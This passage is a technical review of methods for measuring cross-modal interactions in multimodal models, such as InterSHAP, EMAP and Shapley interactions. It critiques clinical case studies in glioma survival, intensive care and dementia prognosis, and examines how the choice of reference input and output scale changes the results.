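Baniecki and colleagues built a harder version by combining four ImageNet pictures into one and naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of the total absolute interaction that has the expected sign. The expected sign is positive between a word and the object it names, and negative between a word and the other objects.

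| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (one score per token) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods that give each token a single score can't do well when the text names several objects. They give a patch the same score for every word, so with four words, a positive score is right for one and wrong for the other three. Among the pairwise methods, integrated Jacobians beat FIxLIP whenever the text names more than one object, although FIxLIP does better on deletion. An explanation can therefore be better at predicting masked scores but worse at matching words to objects.

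A low score in the pointing game can result from the model rather than the explanation method. Moeller and colleagues took a CLIP model pretrained on LAION, a large web dataset, and fine-tuned it on MSCOCO captions without box labels. Its pointing accuracy rose from 63.3% to 83.2% with the same explanation method. About half of the clear failures they examined came from scenes where certain objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields and bathrooms. If CLIP recognizes a baseball bat partly from the field around it, an accurate explanation should highlight the field, which would be scored as an error in the pointing game.

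Changing the caption provides evidence that doesn't rely on masks or boxes alone. In 100 hand-edited MSCOCO examples, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one. The similarity score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the interaction between the replaced word and the original object's region. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the interaction in 74.1%. Both versions of each caption are ordinary sentences and the image is unaltered, so strange inputs can't explain the result.

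Even this doesn't show how the model computes its score. A network could obtain xz by multiplying x and z, or by subtracting the square of their difference from the square of their sum and dividing by four. The two networks give the same output for every input, so FIxLIP and MultiSHAP would assign them identical interactions. Finding out which calculation a network performs requires examining or altering its internal activations. Moeller and colleagues use hidden layers only as the place where they assign scores, and they caution that their attributions aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

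## Case studies in clinical models

Wenderoth and colleagues developed InterSHAP mainly for medicine, where one patient may have several kinds of data and doctors need explanations for individual patients. They and others report small interaction shares for clinical models, from 0.4% to about 12%. It is hard to tell whether these figures reflect the biology, the data or only the models.

### Cell types and intensive care

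The first medical dataset used to test InterSHAP contains 7,132 blood-forming cells from three donors. The networks received the levels of 140 proteins and the activity of 4,000 genes (measured as RNA), and predicted which of four types each cell belonged to. The InterSHAP score was 1.9% for early fusion, 1.5% for a network that joins the modalities midway, and 0.4% for late fusion.

The values behind these averages differ greatly between cell types. For the early-fusion network, the table shows how much the two modalities together raise the probability of the predicted type, and how much of that rise comes from their interaction.

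| Predicted type | Cells in dataset | Rise in probability | Part due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erythrocyte progenitor | 3,551 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Neutrophil progenitor | 3,121 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Monocyte progenitor | 363 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| B-lymphocyte progenitor | 97 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Predictions for the B-lymphocytes depend largely on cross-modal interactions, but those for the monocytes do not, so the results only partly support Wenderoth and colleagues' conclusion that this is true of the rarer cell types. The test set also probably contained only about 15 B-lymphocytes.

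None of the three networks lost performance under EMAP. The paper's explanation is that the rare types are too few to matter, but the F1 score it used weights each type equally, so B-lymphocytes determine a quarter of the score. A likelier explanation is that the two methods used different outputs. If EMAP used logits, the interaction in the probabilities could come from converting logits into probabilities, which doesn't change the predicted type.

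The second dataset, MIMIC-III, has 36,212 records from intensive care. One modality consists of 12 measurements, such as heart rate, taken hourly for a day, and the other consists of five fixed facts, such as age. The two tasks were to predict whether a patient had a diagnosis code in the tumour group and which of six time ranges the patient's death would fall in. Wenderoth and colleagues compared a baseline network with an MVAE, which compresses both modalities into one shared representation.

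| Task and model | InterSHAP | EMAP gap (F1 points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour codes, baseline | 1.2% | 0 | 56.8% |
| Tumour codes, MVAE | 6.8% | 1.2 | 58.0% |
| Time of death, baseline | 11.0% | −0.8 | 15.5% |
| Time of death, MVAE | 12.3% | 0.9 | 15.7% |

Wenderoth and colleagues link the higher interaction shares for time of death to a harder task, but neither model had learned that task. They report in their appendix that 76% of patients fall into one class, so always predicting that class would give an F1 score of about 14.4%. Networks that received only one modality scored 17.8% and 16.5%, better than both combined models. An interaction share of 11% or 12% in such models is therefore not evidence that predicting time of death requires combining the two modalities. The same caution applies to the InterSHAP scores on MIMIC data in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck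 for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*.

### Survival with glioma

Many cancer models combine microscope slides of a tumour with genetic data, and their designers often assume that interactions between the two are important. *PS3* (2025), a paper on a survival model, describes late fusion as "suboptimal" because it fails to capture these interactions. In *MIST* (2026), Yavuz, Kahya and colleagues used genetic features to select information from the slides before prediction. Their model ranked patients' survival better than standard fusion methods did in four external patient groups. This doesn't establish that interactions caused the improvement, because the selection step may simply find regions that are informative for every patient.

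Swift, Ye and O'Reilly measured the interactions directly in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*. They used public data from The Cancer Genome Atlas on 575 patients with gliomas, the most common primary malignant brain tumours. Sixty-seven patients had glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, and 508 had lower-grade tumours. During follow-up, 195 patients died.

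Separate encoders turned each patient's slides and the activity of 12,778 genes into two lists of 2,048 numbers. Four networks then combined the lists in different ways:

- *Early fusion* joins the two lists and passes them through ordinary network layers.
- *Cross-attention* uses each modality to decide how to weight information from the other.
- *Bilinear fusion* derives 64 numbers from each modality and multiplies them in pairs.
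- *Gated fusion* averages the two modalities, with weights that depend on both.

Each network outputs a *log-risk*, as in the Cox model, a standard method for survival data. The exponential of the log-risk is the ratio of a patient's predicted death rate to a baseline rate. Swift and colleagues applied InterSHAP to the log-risk because taking the exponential creates interactions of its own. For example, if the slide doubles the predicted death rate and the RNA triples it, together they multiply it by six. The log-risk is then additive, but the second difference in the death rate, relative to baseline, is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

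The average encoding over the dataset replaced a missing modality. The table gives results for 115 test patients over five training runs. The C-index is the probability that a model puts two patients in the right order of survival, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Design | C-index | Slide share | RNA share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
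| Gated fusion | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Bilinear fusion | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |

The paper calls this a variance decomposition, but its formula sums absolute values, so the shares are not comparable with EMAP's variance shares. The formula takes the absolute values patient by patient, so interactions of opposite sign cannot cancel as they can in the original global score.

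Swift and colleagues repeated the measurement for cross-attention with other replacements for the missing modality. The interaction share was 3.03% with average encodings, 3.51% with encodings from other patients and 12.13% with zeros. They attribute the last figure to inputs unlike any the network had seen. It is reassuring that the first two figures are close, since average encodings don't come from any real patient. Still, switching from averages to zeros changed the share by 9.1 percentage points, more than the 1.8-point difference among the four designs.

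### An error in the worked example

The paper illustrates its formula with the four outputs from the earlier two-modality example, here the log-risk of an imaginary patient: 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with the slide alone, 0.6 with the RNA alone and 1.05 with both. It gives 0.425 for the slide, 0.6 for the RNA and 0.025 for the interaction, which sum to 1.05. But its own formula for the RNA gives

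½ × (0.6 − 0) + ½ × (1.05 − 0.4) = 0.625

With this value, the three terms sum to 1.075, more than the output they are supposed to split. The slide and RNA terms are Shapley values, which together already include the whole interaction between the two modalities. The paper then adds half of that interaction again as a separate term.

If the interaction is counted once and in full, as shown earlier, it makes up about 4.8% of the output instead of the printed 2.4%. The 4.8% is a recalculation for this example, not a result from the paper. Its match with the early-fusion network's score is a coincidence.

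Doubling the study's results in the same way would be wrong. The paper reports a score of 99.7% on artificial survival data that follow an XOR rule. If only the complete input has an effect, as in pure XOR with an average reference, the printed formula makes all three terms equal in size and gives a score of 33%. The software therefore probably uses a different formula, and the published shares don't show which one.

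### Do better models use less interaction?

The paper's central finding is an "inverse relationship" between performance and interaction. The rank correlation across the four designs is −0.80, and Swift and colleagues advise interpreting it with caution. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would still occur one time in six.

The relationship also depends heavily on the early-fusion network, which is much weaker than the others. More careful tuning raised its C-index to 0.71. The other three networks have nearly equal C-indices. Gated fusion predicted far better than early fusion, but their interaction shares did not differ significantly. In a ten-fold cross-validation, early fusion had an interaction share of only 1.05%, compared with 4.82% on the test patients. The paper does not explain the difference. With the lower figure, early fusion would have the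 least interaction of the four designs instead of the most.

A more defensible conclusion is that interactions were small in all four designs. Swift and colleagues find this especially striking for bilinear fusion, which they say cannot suppress its multiplications. But interactions can be small even without that suppression, because a product can be nearly additive. In the earlier example, interaction accounted for only 5% of a product's variance.

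They also suggest that the encoders may absorb interactions before the fusion step. An encoder that receives only slides cannot compute an interaction with RNA, but it can discard information needed for one. Training it separately does not reward it for keeping a tissue pattern that predicts survival only in combination with a certain gene profile. The slide encoder had learned from ordinary photographs, and the study averaged its outputs over each slide, which loses the arrangement of the tissue. Low interaction in these networks is therefore not evidence that tissue structure and gene activity affect survival independently. Training the encoders together with the fusion step could produce more interaction, but the study leaves this for future work.

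The paper states that all four designs outperformed single-modality models but doesn't give the single-modality scores. *Multimodal deep learning to predict prognosis in adult and pediatric brain tumors* (Steyaert, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports such scores, and the study copies its data processing. Its measure is the average of the C-index and one minus a prediction error. In cross-validation on four-fifths of the 783 adult patients, the measure was 0.807 for slides alone, 0.809 for gene activity alone, 0.831 for early fusion and 0.832 for late fusion. Late fusion here fits a new Cox regression to the finished risk scores from the two modalities. If that regression is linear, the log-risk is additive, and late fusion's gain over one modality did not require interaction.

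Swift and colleagues did not test their networks on patients from another source. Steyaert and colleagues tested theirs on 97 glioblastoma patients from a separate collection, where early fusion scored 0.710, late fusion 0.696 and the better single modality 0.679. Early fusion's small lead might reflect useful cross-modal interactions, but Steyaert and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores.

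### What a score says about a patient

Swift and colleagues also computed an interaction score for each patient. Patients who scored above the median survived a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the rest, and died at 1.96 times the rate. The high-scoring patients were older, more often had glioblastoma and were less able to carry out daily activities. Adjusting for age, sex, tumour type and daily functioning reduced the ratio of death rates to 1.42.

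The reported 95% confidence interval for the first ratio, 1.76 to 2.18, is too narrow for a study with 195 deaths. Even if the deaths were split evenly between the two groups, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. The analysis may have counted the same patients several times, for example once per training run. It also appears to cover the whole cohort, including the patients whose survival times were used to train the networks.

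The more basic problem is that the score comes from a model trained to predict survival. Swift and colleagues stress that the score should therefore correlate with survival, and that this correlation is not independent evidence about prognosis. Suppose a model's log-risk is the product of a slide feature and an RNA feature, each with an average of 3. A patient with 3.5 for both features has two main effects of 1.5 and an interaction of 0.25, which is 8% of the total. A patient with 5 for both has two main effects of 6 and an interaction of 4, which is 25%. The second patient has a higher predicted risk and a higher interaction share, although the model applies the same rule to both patients. In a cohort where a minority of patients have risks far above average, the interaction share would tend to be higher among those who die early.

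Swift and colleagues speculate that a high score may mark tumours whose tissue and genes indicate different outcomes. In the example, though, both features of the high-scoring patient indicate high risk. Testing whether the score adds anything would require new patients and an adjustment for the model's own predicted risk, which the study did not make.

If a patient's interaction is close to zero, a clinician can explain the slide's effect on this model's prediction separately from the RNA's, relative to the chosen reference. If the interaction is large, a statement such as "the slide raises this patient's risk" is incomplete, because the size or even the direction of the slide's effect depends on the RNA. The clinician can't tell from the interaction score whether the prediction is right or whether the treatment should change.

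### Credit for tests that nobody performed

These explanations assume that the patient has had every test. When a test is missing, the model still needs some input in its place, and Shapley values can assign credit to that substitute. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this *phantom attribution* and measures it as the absent modalities' share of the total absolute Shapley value.

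The study used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, all with complete data in six modalities. Of these, 91 developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid every combination of the four costly modalities (MRI scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal-fluid tests and genotype) but always kept cognitive tests and demographics. The table compares five ways of handling the hidden modalities, averaged over the 15 combinations. The Shapley values compare each input with a reference, which was either the average participant or a sample of real participants.

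| Treatment of a missing modality | Phantom share, average reference | Phantom share, sampled reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Fill in values predicted from the other tests | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Fill in the average and flag it as missing | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Use a learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Leave the modality out | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The zero in the first row is an artefact because the substitute and the reference are the same average values, so swapping one for the other cannot change the output. Kamalov therefore recommends the sampled reference and asks researchers always to state which reference they used. With the sampled reference, the phantom share rose from 5–10% with one modality missing to 28–45% with all four missing. PET received the most phantom credit.

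Correlation between the tests may explain this credit. A model can use poor memory scores to predict that a missing PET scan would probably have been abnormal, and the Shapley calculation may credit that prediction to PET. This would fit the high phantom share when missing values were filled in from the other tests. Kamalov suggests that some of the credit may reflect real information, because not having had a test can itself predict a patient's outcome. That is unlikely to explain these results, since the models were trained on participants with complete data, and the placeholder and leave-out methods hid modalities at random.

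In the same study, four language models turned the attributions into 51,200 short reports for doctors. When the prompt did not say which tests were missing, the three open-weight models acknowledged a missing test 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests raised this to 88%, and claims that cited them as evidence fell from 2.1% to 0.1%. Kamalov writes that each unit of phantom attribution doubles the odds of such a claim. One unit is the entire range from 0% to 100%, so going from a phantom share of 12% to 23% would raise the odds by only about 8%.

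The proposed remedy is to publish the phantom share with its reference, tell the language model which tests are missing, and check its claims by rerunning the prediction model. Flagging missing values produced the least phantom attribution, but no treatment of missing data removed it. Checking helped most with statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction. It raised the share of these that were correct from 27–41% to 69% for the open-weight models, and to 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model.

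Those checks used the hidden test results, which doctors don't have for an untested patient. Kamalov suggests running the model on hypothetical results instead, or leaving such statements out. Hypothetical results could show only whether a test might change the prediction.

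## How results depend on the stand-in for missing input and on the output scale

In the glioma study, replacing missing encodings with zeros instead of averages raised the interaction share from 3% to 12% for the same network. EMAP, Shapley values and interaction indices all use a model's outputs for inputs it may never receive in practice. EMAP pairs each caption with hundreds of pictures it doesn't describe, and Shapley methods black out parts of a photograph or combine one patient's slides with another's RNA.

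Some of these inputs are impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that if a model receives both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status among patients produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a feature defined as the product of two others. If its value is replaced with one from another example, it almost always stops equaling that product, and the model has to extrapolate to a combination unlike any in its training data.

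### Ways to fill in a missing input

| Stand-in | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A black image or an all-zero encoding | The model may never have seen one, or may treat it as evidence |
| Mask token | A caption with hidden words | Training may have hidden only a few words at a time |
| Dataset mean | An average image or encoding | It may resemble no real example |
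| Independent draws | Inputs from other examples | They may contradict the input that remains |
| Conditional draws | Inputs that plausibly accompany the one that remains | They require a second model and can credit inputs that the first model ignores |

When zeros, mask tokens or means replace missing input, the result describes how an example differs from one fixed reference. An input that equals its reference receives no credit, so if black pixels stand for missing patches, the night sky in a photograph will seem irrelevant even when the model relies on its darkness.

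The choice of reference values matters even when every input is ordinary. For a model that multiplies a text feature x by an image feature z, the second difference relative to reference values x₀ and z₀ is (x − x₀)(z − z₀). Suppose x and z are both 3. If both reference values are 0, the interaction is 9, which is the whole output. If both are 2, each main effect is 2 and the interaction is 1, or 20% of the total change from the reference output. If x₀ is 2 and z₀ is 4, the interaction is −1. All three results are correct, because each compares the same input with a different reference.

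Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the freedom to choose a reference input useful. If someone is refused a loan, comparing them with a reference applicant of the same age gives age no credit and attributes the decision to things they can change. When no single reference stands out, one can average the results over references drawn at random from the data.

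### Three functions that agree on the data

Take the earlier data in which a text t and an image v are both 1 in half of the examples and both 0 in the rest. The functions v, (t + v)/2 and tv have the same output on every real pair, but only tv contains an interaction. For the pair in which both inputs are 1, the two references give these results:

| Function | Independent: text, image | Independent: interaction | Conditional: text, image | Conditional: interaction |
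|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0, ½ | 0 | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| (t + v)/2 | ¼, ¼ | 0 | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| tv | ⅜, ⅜ | ¼ | ¼, ¼ | −½ |

With independent draws, tv averages ¼ when both inputs are missing and ½ when one is missing, so the interaction is 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = ¼. With conditional draws, either input determines the other, so the interaction is −½ for all three functions, as found earlier for v.

The conditional columns are identical because conditional values are the same for any two models that agree on all the data, as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The −½ reflects the redundancy of the data, and any function with these outputs on real pairs would give the same value. Conditional draws therefore cannot show which of the three functions is additive.

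This also happens when the inputs match imperfectly. Suppose t and v agree in 90% of examples and the model outputs v, so it never uses the text. When both are 1, conditional draws give the text a credit of 0.2 and the interaction a value of −0.4. When the text is 0 and the image is 1, these values are −0.2 and 0.4. If the inputs are independent, both values are zero, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditional and independent draws always agree in that case.

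It also matters whether val(none) averages over real pairs or separate draws, as in the comparison with EMAP. For tv, using real pairs would raise the interaction in the table from ¼ to ½. An additive function has the same average either way. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, notes that drawing every missing feature separately makes unrealistic combinations more common, but the analysts in its study rated that version the clearest.

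### The case for independent draws

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends independent draws with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, so to find the effect of one input, we set it to a chosen value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. Observing that value in the data is different because it also provides information about the other inputs. A picture may influence the caption that someone writes for it, but a researcher can still give the model that picture with another caption. The argument therefore does not require knowing how pictures and captions cause one another.

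Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define val(S) as the conditional average, and that the independent draws they used to approximate it are the right choice. On this view, estimating the conditional averages more accurately would make SHAP worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the predicted problem in a linear model trained on medical data from 442 people with diabetes. The model did not use seven of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values still gave them credit. Someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude from such values that it uses a forbidden feature.

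Estimating conditional averages directly from the data causes an especially serious problem for images and text. If no caption or picture occurs twice, the only example with a given caption or picture is the original one. Then val(text), val(image) and val(both) all equal the model's output f for that example, while val(none) is the dataset average. Text and image therefore receive equal credit whatever the model computes, and the interaction is the average minus f.

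Avoiding this requires training a second model that supplies plausible substitutes. Frye and colleagues propose either a generative model of the missing inputs or a network that predicts val(S) directly. They found the second option more stable but less flexible. With two whole modalities, the only substitutes needed are images that fit a given text and texts that fit a given image, which an image generator and a captioning model could provide. Any errors in those models would then affect the measured interaction.

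Conditional credit also depends on which inputs are included. In the table, text and image each receive ¼ under conditional draws. Adding an audio recording of the caption as a third copy lowers each share to ⅙, even for the model that outputs v and ignores everything else. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore give different numbers.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposed remedy that adds known causes before their effects, but consider its sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. *RelShap* (2026) also uses known dependencies. In its worked example, a linear model adds αX₁ and βX₂, and X₁ determines X₂ but not the reverse. Accounting for this dependency moves half of X₂'s credit to X₁. It also creates an interaction equal to the negative of X₂'s original credit, although the model is a plain sum.

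### The case for conditional draws

The main objection to independent draws is that they test models on inputs where there is little or no data. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features whose true effects were known. The first five had equal effects, but the first two were strongly correlated. They trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 examples, then measured importance by shuffling one feature at a time. In both kinds of model, the two correlated features ranked above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear regression gave the correct ranking.

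A smaller simulation shows why. The target depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. Almost no training examples combined a large x₁ with a small x₂, so for such inputs each tree in the forest used the prediction from one of the nearest populated regions. The forest's prediction therefore depended on x₂. Neural networks trained in the same way, by contrast, gave widely different predictions from one another for these inputs.

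These results don't contradict Janzing and colleagues. The forest's predictions do change with x₂ in the empty regions, so shuffling correctly detects a property of the forest. But it is misleading about the relationship in the data and about how much x₂ affects the forest's predictions on ordinary examples.

Frye and colleagues tested explanations of outliers. Each normal example consisted of 20 noisy readings of one hidden binary value, while in each outlier the first five readings followed the opposite value. A detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five readings. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations failed at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. With conditional draws, far fewer failed. Independent draws did worse because they often combined readings of opposite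 hidden values, which created outliers during the calculation.

Independent draws can also distort how credit for accuracy is divided. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether abalone were older than the median from closely related measurements, including four weights and three lengths. One feature received a large negative share of the accuracy with independent draws, but conditional draws gave positive shares. A negative score for a modality may therefore reflect impossible combinations rather than harm it does on real examples. Other researchers have shown that a model can behave differently on real and off-distribution inputs, so SHAP values computed from off-distribution inputs can hide how it treats real examples.

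### Choosing a reference for interaction

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right reference depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, recommends independent draws for debugging and for studying a model's mechanism, and conditional draws for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. It notes that Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland prefer conditional values in risk management because independent draws can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features.

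Conditional draws are unsuitable for testing whether a model is additive. They can assign an interaction to an additive model, as in the table, and they can miss a real one. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a caption matches a picture and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains only matching pairs. Conditional draws always produce another match, so every coalition has a value of 1 and neither modality receives any credit. Independent draws usually produce mismatches and attribute the output to interaction, which is correct because the model compares its inputs.

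Zeros, mask tokens, means and independent draws don't depend on the input that remains, so a clearly nonzero interaction with any of them proves that the function is not additive. The size of the interaction is less informative, because it may come mainly from unusual pairs of inputs.

Hooker and Mentch describe a compromise that Hooker proposed in 2007. It finds the additive approximation that is closest to the model where the data are dense, instead of weighting all combinations equally. This requires an estimate of how likely each combination is, which will probably be inaccurate with many features. For images and captions, if only the true pairs had weight and every caption were unique, an additive function could reproduce all the scores, as described earlier, and no interaction would remain. The weights would therefore have to include some new pairings, such as an image with another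 caption that could describe it.

CMA's generated edits are also meant to be realistic, but they can only be used to answer a narrower question because the method selects edits that change the prediction. Similarly, FIxLIP's lightly masked inputs are closer to real ones but show less about what the model does when most of the input is missing.

### Logits and probabilities

Even with a fixed reference, the result depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a model's logit is 0 with neither modality and each modality adds 2. The logits are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, which give

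0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28

The interaction is negative because probabilities cannot exceed 1. After one modality has raised the probability to 0.881, there is little room for the other to raise it further. The same additive model can also produce a positive interaction if it starts from a lower logit:

| Logit with neither | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in probability |
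|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.28 |

InterSHAP's local score for these three cases would be 27%, 0% and 58%, although the model only adds logits. Conversely, if each modality raises a probability of 0.5 by 0.2, the probabilities are additive, but the logits have an interaction of 0.50.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises the same issue for logistic regression by examining whether Shapley values agree when the output is log odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. A Shapley value contains half of any interaction, so converting logits to probabilities changes more than the value's units.

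With three or more classes, taking the logarithm of a probability doesn't restore additivity, because the result depends on every class's logit. The difference between two classes' logits is additive if the logits are.

Logits are the natural scale for asking whether a model does more than add up evidence. In the Bayes' rule example, independent evidence from text and image added up in the logit but not in the probability. Probabilities are more relevant to someone who acts on the model's confidence. If an image raises the score with one text and lowers it with another, as in XOR, it does so on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If the text changes only the size of the image's effect, the interaction may disappear on another scale.

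### Limits of Shapley attributions

The Shapley axioms don't resolve these choices, because they apply only after someone has chosen a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi stress this point. They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's argument that local accuracy, missingness and consistency together determine the Shapley formula. Adding inputs in one fixed order also satisfies all three properties. For a product of three inputs that are each usually 0, this rule gives almost all the credit to the last input, whereas the Shapley formula gives a third to each.

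Kumar and colleagues make a further criticism that applies even when the inputs are independent and the choice of draws doesn't matter. If a model multiplies several features that each average zero, they all receive the same Shapley value, even if one feature's value is much larger than the rest. A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean that increasing the input will raise the score. For example, if the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average score is 0. An input of x = 1 scores 2 and receives a Shapley value of 2, but 2 is the highest possible score, so raising x would lower it.

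Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of how people use these values. In one, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Another found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on how well someone can infer, from a feature's attribution, how the output would respond to small changes in that feature. The theorem covers SHAP and every other method that satisfies the efficiency axiom and, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, bases each feature's attribution only on that feature's function.

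The theorem also assumes that the possible models include sufficiently flexible piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and that the reference distribution includes values outside the small range of interest.

Under these assumptions, the attribution is no better than random guessing in the worst case. Suppose a test uses the attribution to detect models whose output falls as the feature rises, and it detects every such model at least 80% of the time. Then for some models whose output rises with the feature, the test's false alarm rate must be at least 80%, or arbitrarily close to it.

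With one feature, the attribution is f(x) minus the average of f over the reference distribution. Changing f only away from x can shift that average enough to give the attribution any value. A function that rises near x can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see how often attributions fail on ordinary trained models, since their theorem covers only the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

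Later work extends these criticisms. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which exact Shapley values credit irrelevant features and give relevant ones zero, so more accurate estimation would not solve the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its proof relies on the *Rashomon property*, which means that equally good models can rank the same features differently. A ranking from one trained model may therefore not hold for others.

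*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but finds that attributions to groups of features avoid this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. In one example with ten features and a limit on how quickly the output can change, about 20,000 model runs would detect a specified sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

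The second difference is a direct query of this kind, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't undermine its use as a test for interaction. The theorem is, however, a reason to be cautious about using a modality's Shapley value to infer how the prediction would respond to a slightly different image or sentence.

### Checks for a measured interaction

It is worth repeating the measurement with at least two references, such as dataset means and independent draws, and reporting both results. If the sign or the ranking of two models changes, the conclusion depends on the reference. Frye and colleagues also compared the model's outputs on altered and real inputs. A large difference suggests that the measurement depends on behaviour that rarely matters in use, although we would expect a large difference for a model that matches captions to pictures.

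The measurement should also cover both logits and probabilities. If a cross-modal interaction appears only in the probabilities, converting the logits to probabilities created it. Published results are comparable only if they use the same output scale and, for more than two classes, the same choice of class.

Random draws can change the result for a fixed model, so sampling error needs its own check. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explained two neural networks' predictions for 79 cases in a diabetes dataset, using five random seeds. The most important feature changed between seeds in 14% of cases for one network and 17% for the other with independent draws, and in 10% and 13% with conditional draws. Repeating the calculation with newly drawn stand-ins measures this variation, and resampling the examples measures how much a dataset average depends on which examples it includes.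 *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance and reports that existing software lacks them.

A late-fusion model that adds the logits of separately trained text and image classifiers has zero interaction in its logits, so it can be used to test the whole procedure. If every coalition uses the same sampled texts and images, the sampling errors cancel exactly, and any remainder larger than rounding error indicates a mistake in the procedure. With fresh samples for each coalition, the remainder shows how much apparent interaction sampling noise alone can produce. A procedure that always returned zero would also pass, so one should also run it on a model that has learned XOR.

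## Comparison with retrained models and with the information in the data

A post-hoc method keeps a model's weights fixed, so when the image is removed, the model can't compensate by learning to extract more from the text. Retraining allows that adaptation. One trains a new model, either without the image or with an architecture that can only add separate image and text contributions, and measures its performance.

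Testing a trained model and retraining without one modality can give opposite answers about whether that modality matters, and both can be right. Suppose the text and the image are each an exact copy of a two-class label, and a model simply outputs the image's value. Replacing its images with random ones lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%, but a new model trained on the text alone scores 100%. The original model therefore depends on the image even though the task can be solved without it.

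The same difference separates EMAP from a retrained additive model. EMAP looks for the additive function g closest to the model's output f over all pairings. Training looks for the g that best predicts the labels y on the true pairs. With squared error as the training loss,

average of (y − g)² = average of (y − f\*)² + average of (f\* − g)²

where f\*(t,v) is the average label for examples with text t and image v. Only the last term depends on g, so training an additive model also amounts to a projection. But it projects the ideal predictor f\* instead of the trained model f, and it uses the true pairs instead of the full grid. The two projections coincide if the model is ideal and text and image are independent, which is rarely the case.

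### An additive projection that beats an additive model

On the larger of the two Twitter sentiment sets, the linear model scores 76.1%, the support vector machine 80.9%, and the EMAP of the support vector machine 80.7%. The linear model and the EMAP are both additive, but the EMAP is 4.6 points more accurate.

The likely reason is that the polynomial kernel Hessel and Lee gave the support vector machine lets it multiply features within a modality as well as across modalities. EMAP averages over images to find the text's contribution, which turns the product of a text feature and an image feature into the text feature times a constant. EMAP keeps the products within each modality, which a linear model lacks.

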